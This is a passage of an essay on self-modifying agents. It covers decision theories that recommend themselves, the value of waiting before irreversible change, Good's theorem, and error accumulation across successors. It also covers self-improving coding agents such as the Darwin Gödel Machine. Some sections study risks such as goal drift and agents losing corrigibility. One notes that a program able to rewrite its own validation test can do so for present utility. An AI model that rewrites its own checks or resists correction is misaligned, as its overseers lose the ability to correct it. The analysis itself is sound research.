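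There is little direct evidence from programs that rewrite themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (November 2026) tested language models that repeatedly revised themselves. It reports that the words each model used for its core values persisted through many revisions, but that the models differed greatly in when they stopped. Claude stopped immediately, while GPT-4o went on for 101 iterations. The persistence is consistent with the second step, but the study warns that a model can keep the vocabulary of its values while its behaviour changes. The differences in stopping are even weaker evidence, because the models were different from the start. Testing the third step would require giving copies of one model different early changes.

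### Building an agent that defers

In the comments on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that traits of this kind do not correct themselves, but proposes another way to get them right. Designers could build a system whose goal is to defer to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach after more reflection, instead of finding the correct decision theory and prior and building them in. The system would treat its first decision theory as provisional. If people concluded that it should refuse retro-blackmail, it would switch, even though switching was the wrong choice under that theory. Christiano thinks this approach is much more promising, partly because designers already need ways to make a system defer to people about values.

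Yudkowsky replies that the difficulty may reappear in whatever part of the system predicts what people would say. He imagines a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging and gives a program a sensible-seeming prior and utility function. The program behaves well in training, but once it is powerful, it acts bizarrely for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. He argues that a program trained to predict human judgements might fail in the same way. It could learn that people generally approve of acts with good total consequences, then extend that rule to cases where people would recoil. Yudkowsky suspects that Christiano is picturing a superintelligent predictor and counting on some other safeguard to catch its errors in time. Christiano answers that he is not imagining superintelligences and feels just as good about the approach for existing machine learning systems.

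They disagree about how well a system can predict considered human judgement in cases unlike those it was trained on, and the exchange does not settle that. It does show that the second step is false of some agents, because an agent that defers can abandon a decision theory that would otherwise have approved only itself. However, an agent may also want to keep its deference. If it wants to follow one group's considered judgement, it has a reason to reject a successor that would follow another's. Deferring can therefore postpone the choice of a decision theory or a prior, but it makes the choice of whom to defer to more important.

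### Self-recommendation

If several designs are stable, perhaps the agent could choose among decision theories by applying each one to the question of which theory to use. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised this question in 1982. Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so a general enough theory should apply to it. A theory is self-recommending if it permits the agent to choose it.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the test precise. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. A theory passes if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. Meacham excludes agents who expect to forget things, to change their utilities or to depart from the theory, since leaving decisions to a later self with such defects might be a bad choice under any theory.

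Even so, both EDT and CDT fail in some cases. EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent. Its followers take both boxes once they see what is inside, and they can expect beforehand to do worse as a result. CDT fails in a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on, and each piece is worth its size in utility. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT she takes them all and ends with −9. A strategy of taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping would give her almost 1.

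If agents can bind themselves to any strategy, both theories pass. Eve, for example, would bind herself to stop. But agents who follow a theory that passes can still do badly. Meacham describes a predictor that forecasts the agent's choice before she is born. A CDT agent who can bind herself still takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. This is rational according to CDT, because no commitment of hers could have caused box B to be full.

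In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) proves that expected utility theory recommends itself when the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice. In every decision problem, the theory picks an option with the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities, so no other theory can have a higher average expected utility over all the problems the agent might face, however likely each one is. The proof doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the opaque box are related to the choice, and Pettigrew leaves open whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves in such cases.

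He argues that failing the test refutes a theory. If a theory's verdicts about what is permissible are all correct, and one of them is that using the theory is impermissible, then it is irrational to use the correct theory, which he considers absurd. But he does not treat passing as proof that a theory is correct, and the test can't single out one theory, because some poor theories also pass. For example, a theory that says every option is always permissible permits its own use. Arbital gives the example of "Alphabetical Decision Theory", the rule of choosing the first option in alphabetical order, which selects itself over "Causal Decision Theory" because its name comes first.

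Self-recommendation is also weaker than reflective stability. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, passes Pettigrew's test because the agent might face a problem in which every option gives the lowest possible utility. Every theory then has the same worst case, so maximin permits the agent to keep following it or switch to any rival. The branching argument requires theories that rule out their rivals, as the tennis bettor who assigns a probability of 1/3 rules out a chooser who assigns 1/2.

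### Who sees the fork

A designer deciding whether to build a UDT agent or a son of CDT can compare two lasting branches. The CDT agent at 7am faces no such fork if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two successors it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It then has a ranking of all the successors it could install, and it installs the one at the top. It considers UDT a worse successor. If two successors tie for first place, it does not mind which it becomes.

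An uncertain agent can still rank its possible successors by expected utility, using what it now believes. But it may know that its top-ranked successor could turn out to be the wrong one. If the agent could learn more before choosing, it has a reason to care about the branches it would give up.

An agent with incomplete preferences may see two branches and have no ranking that selects one. Suppose the prospector can take a pill that brings contentment in solitude or one that brings deep attachment to a family. The prospector prefers neither, but is not indifferent, because adding a mule to one offer would not make the prospector prefer it.

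An agent may also doubt its own decision theory. Robert Nozick once suggested averaging the expected utilities that EDT and CDT assign to an act. A program unsure whether to follow CDT or UDT could try something similar with retro-blackmail. Suppose it expects the virus for certain if it follows CDT's reasoning. By that reasoning, installing the refusal costs $50 million. By UDT's, it saves $100 million. If the program gives UDT a weight of w and CDT the rest, the average gain in millions of dollars is

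100w − 50(1 − w) = 150w − 50

which is positive when w is above 1/3. A program with a definite weight therefore has a best successor again. It sees a fork if it has no definite weight, or if it doubts that the two theories' figures can be added together. Asking each theory which one to use need not help, as each may approve only itself.

Imprecise probabilities give an agent a fork even in the tennis bet. Suppose you can say only that Paolini's chance of winning is between 1/4 and 3/4, and your rule permits any option that is best by some probability in that range. At any price between £2.50 and £7.50, you may either buy the ticket or refuse it. Buying at every price below £5 and refusing at every price above it is better than tossing a coin whenever the rule permits both. Before you know the price, it raises your expected profit by £0.31, whatever Paolini's true chance is.

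In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) find that popular rules for imprecise probabilities often require this kind of consistency. The rules do not straightforwardly undermine themselves, but they often forbid random picking and require the agent to choose as an expected utility maximiser would. In the tennis bet, the rule permits you to act as though the probability were 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, since each option is best according to some probability in your range. If you rewrote your beliefs to adopt one of them, your successor would want to keep it. You can foresee this, but your present beliefs do not determine which successor you should become.

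## The value of waiting before an irreversible change

An agent that expects to learn more soon can put off choosing a successor. Suppose a pill seller again offers the prospector contentment in solitude (pill A) or deep attachment to a family (pill B), but this time the prospector's preferences are complete. Nobody who takes one pill later wants the other, so the choice is final.

A railway company will announce next year whether it will build a line into the valley. If it doesn't (state a), the valley will stay empty and A will suit the prospector's life better. If it does (state b), a town will grow up and B will be better. By the prospector's present standards, the pills have these utilities:

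| | No railway (state a, probability 0.6) | Railway (state b, probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Pill B | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

Taking neither pill is worth 0. A prospector who has to choose today should take A, which is worth 6.8. One who can wait for the announcement will take whichever pill fits and get 10 in either state, but will get it a year later. The prospector multiplies the value of anything that comes a year late by 0.9, perhaps from impatience or because there is a 10% chance that the pill seller won't come back. Waiting is therefore worth 9.

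Only part of the 9 comes from learning. A prospector who waited a year and heard nothing would still take A, which would be worth 0.9 × 6.8 = 6.12. The announcement adds the other 2.88, which economists call the quasi-option value.

### Quasi-option value

The idea comes from the economics of land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a wild area that nobody can restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk, because using averages ignores what the planner could learn later.

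Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the definition in notation that Michael Hanemann had introduced. There are two periods, and in each the planner can develop the land (1) or leave it alone (0). B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on an unknown fact θ. If the planner leaves the land alone at first and will learn θ before the second period, the plan is worth

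V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the planner will learn nothing, it is worth

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V*(0). The two formulas differ only in whether the planner picks the best option before or after learning θ. Picking afterwards can't be worse on average, so the quasi-option value is never negative. For the prospector, the two second-period options are the pills, and V̂(0) is 9 and V*(0) is 6.12.

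Fisher and Hanemann use partly hypothetical figures to estimate the quasi-option value of preserving the habitat of a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Preserving the habitat has a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, which would come from cheaper corn and be worth at most $6.82 billion. Developing the land has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of up to $7 billion. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, but the quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore leave the land alone for now unless developing it would bring at least that much more than preserving it in the first period.

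Quasi-option value differs from the ordinary value of information because the ordinary value allows for the possibility that the agent would not have waited without the news. Without the announcement, the prospector would take A today for 6.8, so the announcement adds only 9 − 6.8 = 2.2. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a value of information conditional on not having acted yet, and show that it is at least as large as the unconditional value.

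They also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on developing the land. This is reasonable for wild corn, which botanists can study only if nobody ploughs it up, but less reasonable for self-modification. The prospector might find out what attachment to a family is like only by taking pill B. If the change is total and permanent, that knowledge comes too late to use. If half a pill has an effect that wears off, taking it could be worth more than a year of waiting.

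The theory is also more complicated when a change can be made by degrees. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann found that some of his conclusions needed modification when a planner can develop any fraction of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but finds an exception for agents who are very reluctant to accept less in one period for more in another.

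### Now or never

An ordinary expected-utility calculation already accounts for all this if waiting is one of the options. The survey of the mining claim came out at 7.2 without any extra term for flexibility, because the decision tree included a choice after the survey. The same is true of the pills. The prospector compares taking A now (6.8), taking B now (5.2), waiting for the announcement (9) and never taking a pill (0), and waits because that option has the highest expected utility.

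The error is to compare the branches as if the choice were now or never. A common rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead with a project if its net present value is positive, meaning that it is better than doing nothing. Pill A passes that test easily. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows what the rule leaves out by splitting the value of waiting into two parts:

| Quantity | How to calculate it | For the prospector |
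|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Acting now, minus never acting | 6.8 − 0 = 6.8 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without learning, minus never acting | 6.12 − 0 = 6.12 |
| Quasi-option value | Waiting and learning, minus waiting without learning | 9 − 6.12 = 2.88 |

Acting now is better than waiting only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the other two terms, which is 9 here. Those two terms correct a calculation that left out the option to wait, so an agent that has already valued waiting at 9 counts the same benefit twice if it then adds 2.88 for prudence.

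A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If the prospector's discount factor for a year's delay were 0.6 instead of 0.9, waiting would be worth 6 with the announcement and 4.08 without it. The quasi-option value would be 1.92, but taking A today for 6.8 would still be better.

Businesses face the same question when they decide whether to build a factory. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) treat an opportunity to invest like a financial option, a right, but not an obligation, to buy something at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the value of keeping it is part of the cost of investing. With moderate uncertainty, a firm may do best to wait until a project is worth at least twice what it costs.

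Dixit and Pindyck define the value of being able to postpone as

max{act now, wait and learn} − max{act now, never act}

which is 9 − 6.8 = 2.2 for the prospector. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, took up the question of how this relates to the older concept, and Traeger shows that the two are different. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for an agent that is going to wait anyway. Dixit and Pindyck's value also subtracts the cost of the delay. The prospector gains 2.88 from the news and loses 6.8 − 6.12 = 0.68 by taking the pill a year later, which leaves 2.2.

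### When acting at once is better

The case for waiting depends on how hard it is to correct a wrong choice. Suppose that someone who has taken the wrong pill can switch to the other at a total cost of s, which includes whatever goes wrong before the switch. A prospector who takes A today then gets 10 if no railway comes and 10 − s if one does. The expected utility is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − s) = 10 − 0.4s

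The value of acting at once is greater than 9 when s is below 2.5. If s is above 8, switching isn't worthwhile, and the value is 6.8 as before. A program can lower s by keeping a copy of its old version.

The formula assumes that a prospector who took the wrong pill would switch, but one who has become a contented hermit may not want to join a town that grows up next door. If r is again the probability that someone able to reverse the change will do so, the loss from a wrong choice is s with probability r and 8 otherwise. Even if switching is free (s = 0), acting at once is better than waiting only when r is above about 0.69.

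The two pills may also differ in whether someone who takes them would later switch. Suppose that a prospector who took A would never switch, but one who took B would certainly switch if no railway came, lowering the payoff by 1. Taking B today is then worth 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 9.4, compared with 6.8 for A and 9 for waiting, so B is the best first move even though it is more likely than A to be the wrong pill.

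Waiting is also worth less if the news is unreliable. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists an opportunity to learn as a third requirement for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Suppose the prospector will hear only a rumour, which is correct with probability t whichever way the company decides. Following the rumour is worth 2 + 8t before discounting. If t is 0.6 or less, the rumour has no value, because the prospector does just as well by ignoring it and taking A. The rumour justifies a year's wait only if t is above about 0.69. A prospector who is already at least 87.5% sure that no railway is coming has no reason to wait even for a fully reliable announcement, because taking A today is worth at least 9.

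### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

An agent may also want to keep its options open because it doesn't know what it will want. The prospector, by contrast, knows what to want in an empty valley and in a town, and is unsure only which it will be. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers an agent that chooses a menu now and one item from it later. A diner who doesn't know whether they will want steak or salad tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both to any that serves only one of them.

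Someone who knew what they would order would care only about the best dish on the menu. The diner's preferences don't fit that pattern, because the combined menu is better than either of the smaller ones. Kreps assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and that if adding certain dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a longer menu makes none either. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had a list of possible future tastes s and valued each menu M at

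V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

The sum is over the tastes, and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. If we treat the railway's two possible decisions as the states, include their probabilities in U, and ignore the delay, the menu with only pill A is worth 6.8, the menu with only pill B is worth 5.2, and the menu with both is worth 10.

The list of tastes is a result of the theorem, not an assumption, so an agent can value flexibility without being able to say what it might come to want. But if the agent overlooks a taste it will have, its ranking of menus will give no weight to satisfying that taste.

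Ulysses does not meet Kreps's first condition, because he would rather not have the option of staying with the Sirens. In Kreps's formula, every future taste counts as worth satisfying. The diner does not mind coming to want salad, but Gandhi would not want to keep the pill available in case he later wanted to kill. An extra option is worth having only if the agent, by its present standards, approves of how its later self would use it.

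### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it chooses. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this idea in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds it in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

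In the theorem, the agent can choose one of several acts now, or first learn which of several possible results E is true and then choose among the same acts. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of act f now, and EU(f | E) for its expected utility after the agent has learned E. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

where both maxima are over the available acts f. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent learns.

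Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a proof that is easy to follow with the pills. A's expected utility is 6 from the state without a railway plus 0.8 from the state with one. B's is 1.2 plus 4. An uninformed prospector has to take both amounts from the same pill, so the best available total is A's 6.8. An informed one can take A's 6 and B's 4, for a total of 10. Knowing more can't reduce the total, because the informed prospector could still choose the same pill in both states. Free information would add 3.2, but a year's delay subtracts 1, so the net gain from waiting is 2.2.

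The proof of Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, some of them easy to miss. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion clearly false.

One assumption is that the agent can look at something without changing it. Skyrms's example of its failure is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello tells Abbott he is sure the match is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but that test used it up.

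The theorem also fails under EDT. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers a look inside the opaque box and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An agent following EDT would take both boxes after looking, as it would if the box were transparent. It should therefore expect to find the box empty, so it turns the offer down. Waiting for information can also be harmful when other agents respond to the waiting, which is a reason to commit early.

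### When the later chooser is different

Self-modification mainly threatens two other assumptions. The first is that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs as it now thinks it should and then choose the best act by those beliefs. The second is that its utility function will stay the same. Skyrms illustrates failures of the first with a prisoner who expects a brain worm to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but then picks the worst act available. Neither should want to learn more before choosing.

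Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that a much smaller doubt can have the same effect. Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased. A small bet wins or loses $1, a large bet wins $2 or loses $10, and she can also decline to bet. She may watch the first toss before deciding. By her present lights, whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. If she updates correctly, she will make the small bet on that side, which is worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. But she might overreact and become more than 90% sure of a repeat. She would then make the large bet, which looks good to her at that point but is worth −$2 by her present probabilities. If the chance that she overreacts is ε, watching the first toss is worth

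(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε

This is negative when ε is greater than 1/7, so it is rational for Ann to look away, even if she would never actually overreact. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of updating correctly, because any physical agent, including an AI, can malfunction.

Neth assumes that Ann's utilities stay fixed, but also mentions Good's 1974 result that the theorem does not hold when one agent decides whether a different agent should learn something before choosing. This result bears directly on changes of goals because, for this purpose, a successor with other goals or a different prior is a different agent. In the bet on Paolini's tennis match, leaving the decision to someone with a different probability had a cost even though both people wanted the same thing.

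The prospector can put a price on this risk. Suppose there is a probability d that a lonely winter will leave the prospector determined to take pill B whatever the railway company announces. By today's standards, taking B regardless is worth 5.2, so waiting is now worth

0.9 × [(1 − d) × 10 + d × 5.2] = 9 − 4.32d

This falls below 6.8 when d is above about 0.51. If the winter instead guaranteed that the prospector would choose the wrong pill, waiting would stop being worthwhile once d was above about 0.31.

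Option value therefore depends on who will make the later choice as well as on the options. A prospector who stays unchanged over the year can rely on Good's theorem. A prospector who takes some other pill in the meantime, or expects the year itself to change what matters to them, first has to ask how their later self would use the new information.

### Waiting forever

The prospector has to wait only once, because the railway company's announcement settles the question and a second year's delay would turn 10 into 9. Other agents may always have a reason to wait a little longer. In a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day without end. An owner who waits each day because the wine will be better tomorrow never drinks it, which is the worst outcome.

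No plan is best, because whichever day the owner chooses to drink the wine, the next day would be better. Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't select a day. This is true even if the wine's quality has a ceiling. If drinking on day n is worth 10 − 10/n, for example, waiting another day is still always better. However, an owner who decides in advance to drink on day 1,000 gets 9.99, which is less than 0.01 below the value of any later day.

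Discounting helps if it is strong enough. If the wine is worth n on day n and each day's delay multiplies its value by 0.9, the best days to drink it are the ninth and tenth, which tie at about 3.49. If instead the wine improves by 20% a day, its discounted value still grows by 8% a day, so there is again no best day. An agent that expects to understand its own values better every year could postpone an irreversible change forever in the same way. It needs either a point at which the expected improvement no longer outweighs the loss from delay, or a date it will keep to.

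In the procrastination paradox, waiting has no benefit. A program's goal is for someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave the task to a successor with the same goal and choice. The program trusts its successor to get the button pressed, either directly or through a later successor, so it sees no need to press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

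Each program has relied on a guarantee from the next, in a chain that never ends. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains. Suppose each program reasons with a set of axioms that includes the usual ones for whole numbers, and each set proves that the next is sound, meaning that whatever follows from it is true. If the chain is infinite, none of the sets can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of structures that also contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. A program could then prove that a successor presses the button at some step n, even though n is one of these extra numbers and the step never arrives.

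Some people doubt that this matters in practice, because the paradox disappears if the chain has a last member. A program that knows it has no successor will press the button, and the earlier programs can safely rely on it. Others reply that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, even if the chain is infinite, so a theory that allows endless postponement doesn't capture how people reason.

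A small doubt about the successor is also enough to stop each program from leaving the button to the next. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1, and the next program has a 1% chance of breaking down before it or any later program can press the button. Leaving the task to the next program is then worth at most 0.99, so the present program should press the button now.

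## Self-modification by agents that make mistakes

A program that presses the button because its successor might break down has allowed for its successor's mistakes, but it may also make its own, including in choosing that successor. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents holds only for an agent that always chooses the best available act. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens when an agent's choices are slightly worse than the best available.

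### Four kinds of imperfection

They keep the successor model, in which each step gets a score between 0 and 1 and later scores are discounted by a factor γ. The most an agent can collect from any step onwards is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. They measure the value lost from step t onwards with discounting that starts at step t, so a loss that begins at step 100 counts as much as the same loss beginning at step 1.

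The table gives their bounds on this loss for four kinds of agent, with examples for γ = 0.9 and an error ε of 0.01. In the last row, γ′ is the correct discount factor (here 0.99), and k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discounting to halve a payoff's value (here about 6.6).

| What is imperfect | Size of the error | Most the agent can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | The first policy falls short of the best possible value by at most ε | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
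| Goals | The score it gives any step is wrong by at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| Beliefs | Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 |
| Patience | It discounts by γ instead of γ′ | about (2γ′^k − 1)/(1 − γ′) | 87 out of 100 |

Only the first bound depends on t. An agent with slightly wrong goals, beliefs or patience still optimises perfectly by its own standard, so the theorem for perfect agents implies that it never installs a successor that is worse by that standard. Self-modification therefore doesn't increase the most it can lose.

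A loss that stays constant can still be large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is roughly indifferent between scoring 1 per step for about seven steps and then 0 forever, and scoring 0 for about seven steps and then 1 per step forever. If the correct factor is 0.99, the second option is worth about 87 more. The agent may choose the first, but it would make the same choice if it couldn't modify itself.

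### How a tolerable error grows

Suppose the chess program could win every game, for a total discounted value of 10, and accepts any plan within 0.01 of that. It installs a successor, which installs another, and so on. Together they win the first 66 games and resign the rest. At the first game, the resigned games are worth only 0.9⁶⁶ / (1 − 0.9), or about 0.0096, so the plan is acceptable. At the 67th game, the program then in charge resigns games worth 10 to it, which is everything it could still win.

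Tětek and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that their bound is nearly exact. The bound holds because a loss of δ from step t onwards counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. Since the first policy falls short by at most ε, δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows tenfold about every 22 steps when γ = 0.9 and doubles at every step when γ = 0.5.

A single mistake is enough to cause the decline. A mistake far in the future looks negligible to the agent that makes it, and no later agent has to meet the same standard. Self-modification is not strictly necessary for the decline, since a single fixed policy could also win 66 games and then resign. By contrast, the loss would never exceed 0.01 if each agent in the chain stayed within 0.01 of the best possible value in every situation it reached.

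The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. Suppose some observation at the first step has a probability of 0.001, and the program installs a successor that will resign every game if that observation occurs. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is again acceptable, but if the observation does occur, the program loses nearly everything at once.

How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If it really cares ten times less about a game 22 steps away, it was willing to accept the loss. If its designers chose a discount factor because the distant future is hard to compute, they may care about the 67th game as much as the first. Tětek and colleagues consider this second case likelier. They also stress that they are describing the worst case, in which nobody can correct the agent, and that an actual agent might decline much more slowly or not at all. Knowing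 its own error rate might not protect the agent, because it could make the same errors when it reasons about that rate.

In this model, the successor that resigns can always reinstall the policy that won. It has the same utility function, so going back would be better by its own standard. The obstacle is closest to the epistemic one, since the successor may be too bad at making decisions to recognize what it should do.

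### Changes that make learning harder

An agent might recover from a bad change if it can still learn from the results. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies programs that lose this ability through changes that look like improvements.

Suppose the prospector wants a rule that predicts from a seam's depth whether it is rich. One family of rules calls a seam rich if it is deeper than some cutoff. Such a rule can fit any single seam, but no cutoff fits both a rich shallow seam and a poor deep one. A family's capacity is the largest number of cases it can fit whatever the answers turn out to be, so this family has a capacity of 1. (Wang and colleagues use the usual measure of capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension.) A family with a high enough capacity could fit the prospector's whole record even if coin tosses had decided which seams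 were rich, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that the rule will work on the next seam.

Learning theorists ask for a guarantee that some number of examples is enough to learn a nearly best rule in the family, with high probability, whatever process produces the examples. If a family has capacity K and the learner sees m examples, then with probability 1 − δ the error on those examples differs from the true error by at most about

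√((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

A larger K requires more examples for the same accuracy, and if K is infinite no number is enough for every case.

A program that modifies itself can change the family of rules it learns from. Wang and colleagues proved that the learning guarantee still holds exactly when the union of all the families the program could reach has finite capacity. In that case, the program is in effect choosing from one large family, and the ordinary bound applies. Otherwise, for any number of examples, the program could reach rules that those examples are too few to choose between.

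Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough. Suppose each possible version of the prospector's program contains only one rule, a fixed list of the seams it will call rich. Each version has capacity 0 because it cannot adapt. But a program that checks the record and then becomes the version whose list matches it can fit any record. Wang and colleagues first stated the theorem with a limit on each family and later changed it to cover the families together.

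They call this conflict the utility–learning tension. They imagine a program that makes any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility, which depends on how well it fits the data it has, with a small bonus for capacity. If it can always add a little capacity without fitting the data worse, it will keep doing so until no amount of data can support a guarantee, even though every change was correct by its own utility function. The bonus makes this result easier to prove, since a program that already fits its data perfectly would otherwise have no reason to add capacity. Without the bonus, a program might still add capacity to fit its data better, and nothing in its utility function would indicate when to stop.

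Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new rule must beat the old one by a set margin on separate validation data, and it must belong to a family of rules whose capacity is fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.40, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.05, the program can make at most six changes.

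### Testing the limit

The early version of the paper included a small experiment, which the later version omits. A program fitted curves to artificial data in two classes, with 35% of the labels flipped at random. It had 150 training examples, 60 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and could raise the degree of its curve in steps, up to 30. A program that accepted every increase that didn't worsen its training fit kept raising the degree, and its predictions on the test data got worse. One that applied both conditions made a few early changes and stopped with a lower test error.

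This supports using a validation test more than using a capacity limit. The limit was 31, which is the capacity of a degree-30 curve in one variable. If the experiment counted capacity that way, the limit ruled out nothing, and the program would have stopped because further changes didn't improve its validation results by enough.

In their 2026 paper on correction, Wang and colleagues report results for a program whose family of rules stays fixed while the amount of training varies. Accuracy was 91.7% when training stopped at a preset budget and 91.5% when it continued to more than twice that budget. The gap between test and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. After each version received the same limited set of corrections, accuracy on held-out corrections rose by 0.0050 in the version that had stopped and by 0.0044 in the one that had continued. That difference is in the direction they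 predicted but much smaller than the reported spread of 0.003 to 0.004 in each figure. The program also only trained for longer and did not choose to rewrite anything.

The theorem shows only that an agent can lose a guarantee covering every possible process. The agent may still learn from the actual one, and modern neural networks often predict well despite their enormous capacity. Wang and colleagues reply that one large network may do well, but a program that keeps expanding itself accumulates risks that this luck cannot reliably offset. Their reply is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

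Finite capacity also does not protect against other kinds of change. A program that moves itself to a machine with a fixed number of memory states can lose the ability to learn even the cutoff rule, which has a capacity of 1. After enough different examples, the machine must repeat an earlier state. It then cannot distinguish two records that call for different cutoffs, and more examples would not help.

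Both conditions also depend on whether the program can change them. If it can rewrite the test that its changes must pass, it can do so for the sake of present utility. Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the program cannot alter the test or that any change to the test preserves the same limit.

### Programs that keep their earlier versions

Some programs now rewrite their own code and keep copies of earlier versions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with trials. Its program is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent edits the code of its own tools and working methods but not the language model. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, then joins an archive if it still runs and can still edit code. To make the next version, the system picks a parent from the archive.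 It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but any version can be chosen.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in existing software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues compared this system with a variant that always modifies its latest version. The variant did worse on both benchmarks because it had to build on bad changes. It could go back only if a new version lost the ability to edit code, in which case it returned to the latest version that still had it. Without that exception, a single bad edit could have ended the run by leaving the program unable to repair itself.

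The archive also keeps useful versions that a system retaining only its best version would discard. In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench version, the versions from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants beat every earlier version.

A version's own score can therefore be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a team at the Saudi university KAUST published in 2025, rates each version by its own results combined with those of all its descendants. Suppose version X solves 50 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 70 of 200, while version Y solves 40 of 100 and its descendants 110 of 200. X has the better score, but Y and its descendants form the better line, with a success rate of 50% against 40% for X's. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine randomly draws a plausible success rate for each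 line, given its results so far, and expands the line with the highest draw, so a line with few results can still be chosen. The KAUST team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that had access to the true value of this combined measure could do as well as a Gödel machine.

This measure resembles option value because it values a version for what it could lead to. However, the machine estimates the measure by producing the descendants and testing them, which it can do because trying one line uses only computing time and leaves the others in the archive. A prospector with one life and two permanent pills cannot test the options this way.

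Branches of a coding agent can also merge, whereas different goals or priors may create lasting branches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a system called Group-Evolving Agents that combines changes from different branches. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different versions handled the same task and uses the differences to decide which traits a new version should inherit. A better editing tool found in one branch is worth adding to others because it would help almost any coding agent.

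### What an archive cannot restore

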